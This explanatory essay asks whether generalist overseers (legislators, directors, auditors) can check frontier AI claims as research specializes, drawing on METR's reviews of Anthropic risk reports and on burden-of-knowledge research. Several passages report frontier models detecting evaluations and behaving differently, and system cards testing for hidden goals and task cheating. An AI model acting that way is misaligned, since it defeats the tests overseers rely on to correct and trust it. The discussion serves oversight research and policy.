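# Can generalist oversight institutions keep pace as AI subfields specialize?

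## What generalist oversight of AI is and why specialization matters to it

Generalist oversight of AI is the supervision of AI developers by people who could not do the developers' work. Legislators do it when they write rules for AI companies, directors when they approve a release, and auditors when a question falls outside their specialty. A *generalist overseer* is a person or body with authority over specialized work but without the training to do it. *Lay oversight* is an arrangement in which people from outside the specialty hold the final decision or a decisive share of it. Both exist in other fields too. Few health ministers, for example, can perform surgery. AI may differ in its *frontier knowledge*, meaning what a person must know to make or check a new contribution in the field. There may be more of it than an outsider can learn, and researchers may be splitting it among subfields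 and replacing it faster than an outsider can follow.

### One safety claim and three overseers

In its February 2026 Risk Report, the AI company Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The concern is that an AI able to do research unaided could speed up dangerous science, including work on even stronger AI. Opus 4.6 was a *frontier model*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines this as a general-purpose model no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers usually support such claims with *safety evaluations*, which test whether a model can or will do something dangerous. They report the results in a *system card*, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards.

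Suppose that an auditor, a legislator and a company director each have to decide whether to believe what Anthropic says about the risks from automated R&D. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has already done the auditor's part, with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how thin the support was. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for Claude, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tooling. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so the survey could not distinguish an employee who put the odds at 45% from one who put them at zero.

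Five respondents at first chose a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. METR (2026), summarizing its original review, listed this as a significant issue. METR still accepted the conclusion, based on its own tests of the model and months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous science.

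Spotting these weaknesses took different kinds of knowledge. A non-specialist could see what is wrong with the answer scale, but only after seeing the questionnaire, which Anthropic gave METR in private correspondence. METR's randomized trials with software developers led it to doubt that staff can judge how much of their work AI could do. METR also thought it likely that, as Anthropic assumed, automation of AI research would show up before automation of other dangerous sciences. But even as a specialist auditor, it lacked expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so it did not investigate this assumption deeply.

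A legislator would start from the public documents. The system card disclosed the five differing first answers, so a careful aide could have compared it with the risk report and asked what changed five people's minds. The aide would not need to know how to train a model. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes the necessary skill as knowing which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. This skill seems to be scarce. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him with a boss who wants to do something on AI and no other instructions.

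The director can demand the questionnaire and argue for delaying the release, but mostly sees what managers put in the board papers and has to suspect a problem before asking for more. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing its directors. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not.

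All three overseers face an *information asymmetry*, in which the overseen party knows things the overseer does not and may gain by withholding them. The commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) describes an example from the August report in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public version put AI's speed-up of Anthropic's research at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under two and allowed that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. A reader needs access to both versions to notice the difference, but does not need specialist training.

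*Capture*, the drift of an overseer toward the interests or outlook of those it oversees, happens more slowly, and the overseer's ignorance contributes to it. Transformer reports that company briefings fill the gap where Congress lacks its own technical knowledge, and those briefings reflect the companies' interests.

### The steps of oversight

Oversight has five steps, and expertise matters far more at some of them than at others.

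| Step | What it means for a new model | Where specialist knowledge comes in | What else the step takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a standard | Say how much risk is acceptable and what evidence would show it | Turning the limit into something measurable; choosing the limit is a public judgment | Authority |
| Obtain information | Get test results, internal surveys and incident records | Knowing what to ask for | Authority to compel disclosure; independence in choosing where to look |
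| Interpret it | Work out whether the evidence supports the claim | Throughout | Time; independence |
| Decide | Allow, restrict, delay or refuse | Little, if the interpretation is sound | Authority; independence; time before the release |
| Enforce | Make the decision stick | Checking that the developer complied | Authority; time |

*Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique of how legal frameworks define AI agents, argues that experts tend to be missing from the first step because parliamentary committees, inter-agency groups and public consultations do not routinely bring in engineers at the drafting stage. For the second and third steps, Brundage and colleagues doubt that making developers publish more can be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and readers need expert judgment to make sense of them. They want outside auditors to read the confidential material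 and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

The last two steps are different. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) points out that independent evaluators of AI can examine and warn but cannot stop anything. More expertise would not give them that power. The paper contrasts this with a rocket launch, where the controllers poll every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown, without the person who says it having to win an argument first.

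### A test for meaningful oversight

Oversight is meaningful, rather than merely apparent, when the overseer can get the relevant facts, detect false or misleading claims, and act on what it finds in time.

The first three are close to the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies to AI. In that account, an outside body must be able to observe what the overseen party does, require it to justify itself, and impose consequences. The fourth is clearest in Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition of control, which counts a power to intervene only "while intervention can still alter the outcome". They list its conditions as information, authority, independence and time. They don't list expertise separately, though someone needs it to make use of the information.

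METR's review of the February report does well on the first two questions. METR obtained unpublished evidence, caught the miscounted answer, and expected Anthropic to correct the text. The review does badly on acting. METR had no power over the model, and under the terms of what was still a pilot, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the whole review, though it did not and redacted nothing. The timing was worse. METR began its official review on March 6, 2026 and delivered it on April 27, and it was published on May 8. By then the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months, and Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the report nor the review covered.

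The next round went deeper but had the same difficulty. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the August report, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers learned this on November 5, almost four months after July 15. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. So an overseer can pass the first question even if everyone who depends on its report fails it. A legislator who reads that assessment can check very little of it and has to decide whether to trust METR.

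### Depth, division and speed

People who say that AI has become too specialized to oversee may mean any of three things.

One is depth, the amount one person has to learn before they can check a new result. The economist Benjamin Jones's *burden of knowledge* hypothesis holds that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to study longer, specialize more narrowly or work in larger teams. If AI research fits this hypothesis, depth will keep growing. METR's distrust of the staff survey is a small example of depth, since it drew on years of experience measuring what AI does for programmers. An institution can respond by hiring people who already know the subject and paying them enough to stay. Transformer reports that Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits for this purpose.

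Division is about how many people the knowledge is spread across. METR knew how to test research agents but did not know bioweapons. Anthropic, the developer, had a similar problem, and used AI research as its proxy for all other fields partly because it understood that field best. Hiring one more brilliant person helps little, because the missing knowledge is held by someone in another field. The overseer needs a panel of specialists and someone who notices when a claim falls between the members' fields. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia for auditors who cannot cover everything themselves.

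Knowledge can also go out of date, however shallow or concentrated it is. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks as developers change their models and the software around them. Specialists face this problem too. METR staff found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. To cope with rapid change, an overseer can monitor continuously, attach expiry conditions to its findings, or slow down what it is checking. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have developers publish both how long they take to build a system and how long anyone takes to check it. They insist that building faster than people can check is a choice, though failing to understand a system may be a limit of the science.

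It is easy to choose a remedy for the wrong one of these problems. *Mind The Gap* blames faulty legal definitions on the absence of technical authors, which suggests a lack of depth. But one of its main examples is the OECD's definition of an AI system, which it considers adequate for standard predictive models. The drafters wrote that definition before AI agents had matured, and the G7 and others then reused it without revision. A duty to revise the text every year might have helped more than including an engineer in the original drafting. The remedies can also conflict. Long training adds depth, but an overseer's knowledge may be out of date before the training ends, and a wide panel deals with division but takes longer to reach a view.

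### Two starting positions

On one view, oversight fails unless the overseer's expertise comes close to the developer's. Rost writes that "oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what they oversee," and he argues that this assumption is becoming less true. His example of a system that is easy to oversee is COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates for American courts whether a defendant will reoffend. It predicts little better than untrained volunteers. Its workings are a trade secret, but any competent statistician could check it if a court ordered them disclosed. Frontier models are harder to check because some detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently, so even full access to such a model does not establish how it will act outside the evaluation.

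Alan Rusbridger reaches a similar conclusion from history in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* (2026). He recalls that few British MPs understood the derivatives behind the 2008 financial crash, and that few lawmakers in Britain or America understood the bulk surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. In both cases, almost all the people with the relevant knowledge worked for the institutions that needed oversight.

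People who share this view can draw opposite policy conclusions from it. In 2023 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, argued that nobody outside the industry could know enough to set reasonable limits on AI. He wanted the leading companies to agree on limits among themselves, as Hetzner (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*. Someone equally struck by the knowledge gap could instead conclude that governments should hire the industry's experts. Rusbridger's example of 2008 also weakens Schmidt's argument, because the firms with all the expertise lost control. Rost acknowledges a weakness in his evidence. He rated six arrangements by himself, and the ones that face the most capable AI also tend to have the weakest institutional design. We therefore cannot tell from his comparison whether oversight strains there because the overseers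 understand too little or because they lack proper powers.

The opposing view is that democracies have always governed specialists they could not replace. *The Dilemmas of Democracy* (Pielke, 2025) takes this view from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1960 that "nobody knows enough to run the government". This includes experts, who have chosen to be ignorant of many things in order to know one of them well. Schattschneider saw democracy as a collaboration between ignorant people and experts, and he thought it depended on the ability to judge things by their results and to build relations of confidence and responsibility with those who know more. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute made the related point to Transformer that a legislature consists of amateurs by design, because its members are there to represent different communities, and that they need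 a broker to help them see what they are not being told.

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, calls Congress unprepared and proposes a bipartisan commission like those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of September 11. Schmidt himself had moved some way in this direction by the end of 2024. In remarks quoted by Confino (2024) in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, he said technologists "should not be the only ones making these decisions." He could hold both opinions without contradiction, because the ability to draw a line is separate from the right to approve it.

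The democratic view is sound when results come quickly and people survive them. Drivers don't need to study engines to learn which cars break down. But Anthropic's claim in February 2026 was about a catastrophe that had not happened, and a legislator who waited to judge the claim by its results would learn of an error too late to correct it. For such risks, the democratic view depends almost entirely on Schattschneider's second ability, and so on whether people who cannot check the work can still tell which experts deserve their confidence.

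## Evidence that reaching the frontier takes more knowledge

The burden of knowledge hypothesis starts from the observations that people must learn what earlier generations found before they can add to a field, and that the amount they must learn can change from one generation to the next. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2005) builds these observations into an economic model and tests it on US patent records. The paper is about inventors, but someone who wants to check an inventor's work must learn much of the same material.

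### The circle of knowledge

Jones pictures all knowledge as a circle with a circumference of 1. One stretch might be electronics and another biochemistry. At the start of a career, a person picks a point on the circle and a distance *b* to cover from there, so *b* is the breadth of their expertise. Someone with *b* = 1 would be an expert in everything. The circle also has a depth *D*, which is how much a person must learn to reach the frontier. The total amount learned is breadth times depth, and the cost of that education is

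E = (bD)^ε

where ε is a positive number that sets how quickly the cost rises. If ε is 2, for example, learning twice as much costs four times as much.

Suppose that *D* doubles but people get no more education than before. Since *E* stays the same, *bD* must too, so *b* halves, whatever the value of ε. If each specialist used to cover a tenth of the circle, each now covers a twentieth, and covering the whole circle takes twenty specialists instead of ten. Teams grow for the same reason. An idea that draws on a quarter of the circle used to need three people and now needs five.

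The same arithmetic applies to a committee of overseers. Five specialists whose knowledge doesn't overlap cover half the circle at first, but only a quarter after *D* doubles. They do even worse on claims that cut across specialties. Suppose the members' areas sit side by side and a claim spans a tenth of the circle, starting at a random point. The chance that the members can together follow the whole claim falls from 40% to 15%. To recover, the committee would need ten members, or each of the five would have to learn twice as much. These figures assume that the knowledge needed to check work grows as fast as the knowledge needed to produce it.

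Jones (2010), in *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, worried about this problem in patent and grant review. The US patent office has traditionally given each application to a single examiner. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, uses panels that each cover a narrow area of science. Researchers can make up for narrower expertise by forming bigger teams, but if evaluators don't do the same, they may judge broad ideas badly. The institutes were already concerned that they were failing to fund interdisciplinary research.

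In the full model, the amount of education people get is not fixed. As the economy grows, a good idea earns its inventor more, so people study for longer even if *D* never changes. Longer training alone therefore does not show that the burden is growing. But if people study for longer and still end up narrower (*E* rises while *b* falls), *D* must have risen. Jones writes depth as D = X^δ, where *X* is the economy's productivity, and shows that expertise narrows over time only if δ is greater than 1/ε. He does not assume that δ is positive, so *D* can also fall.

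### Inventors and Nobel laureates

To look for this combination, Jones used about two million US patents from 1975 to 1999. Patents list inventors' names but not their ages, so he ran a program that looked people up on a public birthday website and got 56,281 matches. He needed each person's age at first invention, but someone who first appears in the data in 1978 at the age of 50 may well have patented before 1975. He therefore kept only the 6,541 people who first appeared from 1985 onward and were then between 25 and 35.

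| Measure | Sample | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent | 6,541 inventors, 1985–1999 | Up 0.66 years |
| Inventors per patent | About 2 million patents, 1975–1999 | Up 14.4% |
| Chance that a solo inventor changes field between patents | 215,855 pairs of consecutive patents, 1975–1993 | Down about 6% |

The last row is his measure of specialization. He counted only people who patented alone, because a team member can move into a new field by relying on teammates. On average, solo inventors changed field 53.5% of the time, so the fall was about three percentage points a decade. Teams grew in all 36 technology categories he examined. Field changes became rarer in 34 of them, but the decline was statistically significant in only 20.

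Jones (2009), the journal version under the same title, again reports that age at first invention, specialization and teamwork all rose. In his 2010 policy paper, Jones attributes to the article a sample of 6,541 and an age trend of 6.57 years per century, both the same as in the 2005 working paper. Two other numbers from the working paper are easy to misquote. It mentions "55,000 inventors" whose birth dates Jones found, but the age trend is based on a much smaller group. Its figure of 17% per decade for the growth of teams applies only to patents from the United States.

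The samples have two weaknesses. The age data lean toward people working independently, because the birthday search needed a zip code, and patents give one only when the inventor has not yet signed over the rights. Solo inventors are also hard to compare over time, because as more people join teams, those who still work alone may differ from the solo inventors of 1975.

The trends are also fairly slow. If the chance of changing field tracked *b* exactly, breadth would take about 110 years to halve. A committee of ten could keep up by adding two members over thirty years. So the patent data support the direction of the hypothesis, but they don't show that generalist institutions can't keep up.

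The same pattern of late starts appears among the most celebrated researchers. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) covers 544 Nobel laureates and 286 inventors listed in almanacs of technology. Over a century, the average age at which they did their famous work rose by 5.8 years for the laureates and 4.9 years for the inventors. The increase was about eight years after Jones adjusted for differences in field and country of birth.

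Jones estimates that about 40% of this eight-year increase is demographic, because an older population has more older researchers to make discoveries. The rest came from researchers producing less early in life, without making up for it later. He estimates that the average age at which the Americans became active in research rose from 23 in 1900 to 31 in 2000.

The two world wars offer a test of whether training matters. Future laureates who were between their first degree and their doctorate when a war broke out finished the doctorate about two years later than others. Those interrupted by the Second World War also did their prize-winning work two to three years later, although the First World War had little effect on the timing of that work. This suggests that researchers have to make up lost training, but it doesn't show that the amount of training they need has grown.

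### A test from Soviet mathematics

Many things besides knowledge changed over the 20th century, so a trend over time cannot show that accumulated knowledge makes people specialize and collaborate. In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) therefore used the collapse of the Soviet Union as a case in which a field's knowledge suddenly jumped for an unrelated reason. The Soviet government had severely restricted its mathematicians' travel, foreign publication and contact with colleagues abroad, so much of their work was unknown in the West until about 1990. In 1990 Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, told the *New York Times* about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had asked everyone in America who might have known the answer, and then learned from a Soviet colleague that Soviet mathematicians had done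 a lot of work on such problems.

Soviet mathematicians were very strong in some subfields, such as partial differential equations, and much less so in others, such as abstract harmonic analysis. If the burden of knowledge leads to teamwork, teams should have grown more after 1990 in the subfields where Western mathematicians suddenly had more to learn. Agrawal and colleagues ranked 33 subfields by how much Soviet authors had contributed. They mainly compared the top three with the bottom three, using 133,497 papers from 1970 to 2010. They left out every paper with a Soviet author so that new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians could not explain the result.

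In the Soviet-rich subfields, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 in the 20 years before the collapse to 1.78 in the 20 years after it. In the Soviet-poor subfields it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. After allowing for differences between subfields and years, the researchers estimated an extra increase of 8% in the Soviet-rich subfields. The gap between the two groups was stable from 1971 to 1990, then widened and became statistically significant after about eight years.

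Mathematicians in the Soviet-rich subfields also began to cite more Soviet work, and the number of subtopics each published in fell by 7% relative to the others. Another possible explanation is that many Soviet mathematicians emigrated to America and Europe, and competition for jobs pushed local mathematicians into working together. To check this, Agrawal and colleagues looked at journals local to Japan, where few Soviet mathematicians settled, and found the same pattern.

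This is good evidence that extra knowledge can itself cause specialization and teamwork, because mathematicians need little equipment and cheaper communication would have helped both groups of subfields. But the result depends somewhat on how the subfields are compared. When the researchers used the full ranking of 33 subfields instead of groups, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

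Teams grew by an average of 0.44 authors per paper in the Soviet-rich subfields and by 0.29 in the Soviet-poor subfields, which did not have the same influx of new knowledge. On these raw averages, the Soviet work accounts for only about a third of the growth in the Soviet-rich subfields. The ordinary accumulation of knowledge may explain some of the rest, but this experiment cannot separate it from other causes.

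### Papers and careers since 2010

Nee, Zhong and Ni updated the evidence in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (September 2026). They sampled 500 articles a year from each of six broad fields for 2010 to 2025 and had 47,959 left after exclusions. They estimate that teams grew by 37.3% between 2010 and 2022, much faster than teams in the patent data.

The study measured each paper's breadth using the topics assigned to it by OpenAlex, a public database of research. Topics in the same subfield count as close together, and topics in different fields count as far apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, average breadth fell by 0.0144 between 2010 and 2022, a statistically clear but small decline. Breadth stayed about flat over those years in computer science, AI's parent discipline. However, AI is only part of computer science, and other researchers have measured AI research directly.

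The result for individuals is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Nee and colleagues reconstructed the publishing histories of 1,316 established researchers and compared how widely each had published in the previous five years. Average breadth rose by 0.019 between 2010–2014 and 2019–2022, with a margin of error that included zero. If people were becoming narrower at close to the rate the patent data suggest, we might expect average breadth to have fallen.

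One possible explanation is that publication records are a poor guide to what a person knows. A statistician who joins a cancer study and then a climate study will have a broad record, even if she did only the statistics in both. This is why Jones had restricted his measure to people working alone. When he looked at inventors working in teams, he found that they changed fields as often as ever. The new result agrees with that finding, so it does not refute the claim that individuals know a narrower range of things, but it doesn't support it either. The best evidence for that claim is still the older data on solo inventors and mathematicians.

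Generative AI might reverse these trends by helping one person search an unfamiliar literature or borrow another field's methods. To check, Nee and colleagues projected each field's earlier trend in paper breadth to 2023–2025. Papers were narrower than projected in four fields and broader in two, with no systematic break overall. Papers in the subfields that had already been closest to AI did not change more than papers in other subfields.

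Individual researchers published a little more broadly in 2023–2025 than in 2010–2014, by 0.033 on the same scale. The increase was only about half as large, and no longer statistically clear, when measured over each person's last ten works instead of their last five years. Some of it may therefore reflect people publishing more papers rather than learning more subjects. Three years is also a short time to see a change in people's careers.

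### Other explanations for the trends

Larger teams are weak evidence on their own because many things can produce them. Agrawal and colleagues list several, including cheaper communication and expensive equipment that laboratories have to share. Researchers may also now list as coauthors people they would once have thanked in the acknowledgments. Those whose promotion depends on publishing a lot can also spread their risk by joining several projects.

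How an overseer should respond depends on why researchers work together. If physicists collaborate because they all need the same particle accelerator, a panel judging their proposal doesn't have to grow, since it doesn't need the accelerator. But if they collaborate because none of them understands the whole problem, a panel of the old size may not understand it either.

Critics can also blame the institutions of science. Cautious funders may prefer safe projects by established researchers, and competition for jobs may add years of training that discovery doesn't require. Academics would then start later, specialize more and work in larger teams, even if the frontier were no harder to reach. Reforming funding and hiring would help with that, but it would not reduce the amount of accumulated knowledge.

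This probably explains some of what happened in universities, but Jones found rising ages and growing teams in every category of patent owner, including companies, governments and individuals. In his study of laureates, he points out that prize-winning economists got older too, although economists have had little need for the large grants that might favor senior people.

Jones's model also predicts a pattern across fields that the critics' explanations do not obviously predict. Under the model, people in deeper fields specialize more narrowly and work in bigger teams, but they do not study for longer than people elsewhere. Longer study would make a field less attractive, and people would enter other fields until the rewards evened out. Jones measured depth by tracing the patents that each patent cited, then the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more ancestors had larger teams,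 even within the same technology category. Average team size ranged from 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs, while the average age at first patent was about 29 in most categories. However, the similar ages are weaker evidence than they seem. He included only people who first patented between the ages of 23 and 33, so the averages could not have differed by much.

### When new knowledge replaces old

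A more basic objection is that progress does not always add to what people have to learn. Once astronomers accepted that planets move in ellipses around the sun, their students no longer had to master the complicated system of circles used before. Jones's model allows for this, since a new theory can reduce *D*, and he found a case where this seems to have happened.

Between 1900 and the late 1920s, physicists replaced much of their old picture of the world with quantum mechanics. Jones reports that over the same period, Nobel-winning physicists completed their doctorates and did their great work at younger and younger ages, while these ages kept rising in other fields. The ages began to rise in physics too once quantum mechanics was established and had a growing literature. This supports the idea that how long people train depends on how much there is to learn. It also means that the burden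 of knowledge tends to grow but can shrink, though Jones infers from the long rise in ages that revolutions like quantum mechanics are rare.

*Science is getting harder*, a review of research on scientific progress from New Things Under the Sun, similarly concludes that reaching the frontier generally takes more knowledge over time, though probably not always. Citation patterns offer some support. Since 1955, the share of citations that go to recent papers has fallen sharply, mainly because researchers cite much more old work than they used to. One would expect the opposite if new discoveries regularly made old ones irrelevant. But the scientific workforce has also aged, and older scientists may cite the papers they know best. Inventors have less reason to please senior academics, and those who cite scientific papers in their patents have also been citing fewer recent ones, with the average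 falling from about 4 around 2000 to under 3.5 by 2015.

Even when old knowledge stays useful, not everyone has to learn it. Jones notes that researchers published 941,000 journal articles in 2006 and that the annual number was doubling every 13 years, so a person who reads a fixed number of articles will know a smaller share of them each year. This growth overstates how much more a researcher has to learn, because most articles are irrelevant to any given discovery and people can use tools they don't understand. A biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one. Overseers can rely on such tools less often. If a surprising result might come from a fault in the microscope, someone checking the result has to know enough about microscopes to find out.

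## How AI research is dividing into specialties

Inventors and mathematicians seem to be specializing slowly, and Nee and colleagues found no narrowing of papers in computer science as a whole between 2010 and 2022. AI could still be dividing faster than computer science as a whole. Its division into specialties is much harder to measure than its growth, which is easy to measure because AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, whose organizers keep detailed counts.

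### The volume of research

Three of the main conferences cover machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. That is growth of about 18% a year, which doubles the number roughly every four years. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. ICML accepted 6,352 papers that year, and the 536 it chose as "spotlights" made up 2.2% of submissions, according to 陈 (2026), *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总*. That implies about 24,000 submissions.

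An overseer who read four papers every working day, 250 days a year, would need more than five years to read the 5,355 papers that ICLR accepted for 2026. Adding ICML's papers and the 5,290 that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 brings the total to 16,997, or 17 years of reading for one year of conferences. Nobody in the field reads everything either, and most of these papers have no bearing on whether a particular model is safe. But an overseer can't follow AI research as a whole and has to choose parts of it.

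NeurIPS (2026) now asks for a plain-language summary of up to 150 words for each accepted paper, partly to help policymakers. If the conference accepted as many papers as in 2025, someone reading 250 words a minute could read all the summaries in about 53 hours. This would be a quick way to find out what researchers are working on, but it would not check their claims, because researchers write the summaries of their own work.

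### Five subfields over 25 years

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. It sorts the papers by conference into computer vision, natural language processing, machine learning, web and information retrieval (including search engines), and general AI.

Teams grew in all five fields. In web and information retrieval, where teams were largest, the average paper had 3.1 authors in 2000–2004 and 5.1 in 2020–2024. In general AI, the average rose from 2.5 to 4.5. These are increases of 29% and 35% a decade, at least twice the rate Jones found among inventors. Not all of this growth reflects division of knowledge. For example, one vision paper has 100 authors because it summarizes a competition, and such papers typically list everyone who took part.

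To see whether the subfields were drifting apart, Li and colleagues counted how often papers in one subfield cited papers in another. They divided the count by the number they would expect if citations fell at random:

E = (Nᵢ/N) × (Nⱼ/N) × C

Here Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of papers in the two subfields, *N* is the number in all five, and *C* is the total number of citations. Vision papers made up 27% of the total, so if citations were random, about 7% would run from one vision paper to another. The actual share was 5.3 times as high.

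| Citations | Ratio to chance, earliest period | Ratio to chance, latest period |
|---|---|---|
| Vision to vision | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| General AI to general AI | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Vision to machine learning | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Language to machine learning | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Vision researchers came to cite their own subfield relatively more, while most other subfields came to cite themselves relatively less. Researchers in both vision and language also drew more on machine learning. The vision result may be partly an artifact, because the ratio used to measure self-citation adjusts for the number of papers in a subfield but not for the number of citations each paper attracts. Vision papers became extremely popular in this period, which would raise the ratio even if vision researchers were no more isolated than before.

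Other measurements in the study are evidence against division. Li and colleagues used software to place papers with similar content near each other on a map. In 2000–2009 the subfields formed separate clusters, but by 2020–2024 the boundaries had blurred, and vision and language research overlapped in models that handle both images and text. These maps are only suggestive, because flattening complicated text data into two dimensions distorts the distances between papers. In a separate measurement, the range of outside disciplines that papers cited stayed about the same.

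Someone with a grounding in machine learning can probably get further into vision and language research today than in 2000, because the methods of the two fields have more in common. That would help a generalist overseer. But subfields that share basic methods can still contain many small specialties, which a comparison of five large groups would miss.

Workshops, the short themed meetings that accompany a conference, give a rough idea of how many such specialties there are. NeurIPS held 63 workshops in 2025. For 2026, it received 477 proposals and accepted 102 (NeurIPS, 2026). Some of the increase must come from more rooms, because the 2026 conference takes place in three cities instead of two.

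### Narrowing within one family of models

In 2018, Google researchers introduced BERT, a model that represents the meaning of text, and others then adapted it for more specific uses, such as BioBERT for biomedical writing. In *Constructing BERT Models*, Cao and Li (2026) examined 4,208 papers on BERT and models based on it to find out whether later work was narrower.

Cao and Li first used citations to work out which versions built on which, and gave each version a generation score. A paper's score was the average for the versions named in its abstract. Scores ran from 0 to 14.88, with a mean of 2.35. To measure breadth, they counted the concepts that the research database OpenAlex had assigned to each paper, from broad disciplines through intermediate topics such as machine learning to specific topics such as neural networks.

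Each additional generation was associated with 0.058 fewer specific topics per paper, from an average of 5.4, after adjustment for publication year and other differences. A paper about two generations later than another would have only 0.12 fewer, a drop of roughly 2%. The number of broad disciplines also fell slightly, while the number of intermediate topics showed no clear change. Publication year had a larger effect on breadth than generation did.

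Later generations also had larger teams. Cao and Li report that teams at the top of the range of scores had 0.31 more authors than teams at the bottom, but their model appears to estimate proportional changes. If so, teams at the top would be about 37% larger, which is one or two extra people.

The direction of the effect on breadth fits the burden of knowledge hypothesis, but the effect is too small to change how anyone should organize oversight. Narrowing is also easy to find with BERT, because people adapt general tools to hospitals, courts and banks. Each adaptation is narrower than the original, whether or not it takes more knowledge to produce.

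### What different safety specialists know

Citation counts also reveal little about how knowledge is divided within AI safety, where an overseer is most likely to need that knowledge. A developer might report that its new model failed most tasks in a test of hacking ability, and conclude that the model is safe to release.

A *dangerous-capability evaluator*, who tests whether models can do harmful things, would ask how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed. A model's score depends on its tools, its instructions and the number of attempts it gets. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The evaluator would also ask how human experts did on the same tasks, since a model's failure is not very reassuring if professionals fail too.

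An *interpretability researcher* studies the numerical activity inside a model to learn how it produces its answers. They might check whether the model was treating the situation as a test, in which case it might behave differently elsewhere. A pattern of activity that appears during tests could be a side effect, so the researcher has to suppress it and see whether the model's behavior changes. An evaluator with years of experience running tests may not be able to tell whether the researcher did this properly.

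Security engineers would start with the computers. They know how someone could steal the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run it. A thief with the weights could retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so a test of the protected version would underestimate the danger. The engineers would also check whether the test environment was cut off from the internet.

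System cards draw on several specialties. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 had 60 pages in March 2023, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had about 120 in May 2025. Two documents from different companies can't establish a trend, and a long card that explains its methods may be easier to check than a short one that doesn't. But Anthropic's card included assessments of whether the model had hidden goals or cheated on tasks, and whether its own welfare might matter. It is hard to think of one profession that would prepare someone to judge all of those subjects. If specialists divided the work, each could approve their own part of the evidence while the overall conclusion was still wrong.

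### Strain on expert reviewers

The field's own reviewers have trouble covering it too. NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers for its main program in 2025, along with 1,663 *area chairs*, who weigh the reviews and recommend decisions. In NeurIPS's review of the process, the program chairs reported recruiting more area chairs through self-nomination, so more of them were doing the job for the first time. Researchers were also arriving from fields as different as statistical physics and psychology. The chairs warned that existing reviewers "may not be topically qualified", and that even experienced ones may struggle where a community of experts is still forming.

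Some reviewers raised their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. An outsider who saw only the scores would have thought these reviewers were convinced. Willing reviewers are also getting hard to find. NeurIPS invited 1,021 people to assess the workshop proposals for 2026, and only 353 agreed.

For ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. The organizers suspected that some reviewers were having AI write their reviews, so they ran two detection programs on every review and alerted area chairs when both classified one as entirely AI-generated. They also found that many submissions cited publications that did not exist. Software flagged suspicious references, at least three people examined each flagged paper, and the organizers rejected the confirmed cases. Checking whether a reference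 exists takes time but no knowledge of AI, and the organizers did not have enough time to check every reference by hand. Other problems that year also had little to do with expertise. Someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released reviewers' identities, which led to threats and attempts at collusion.

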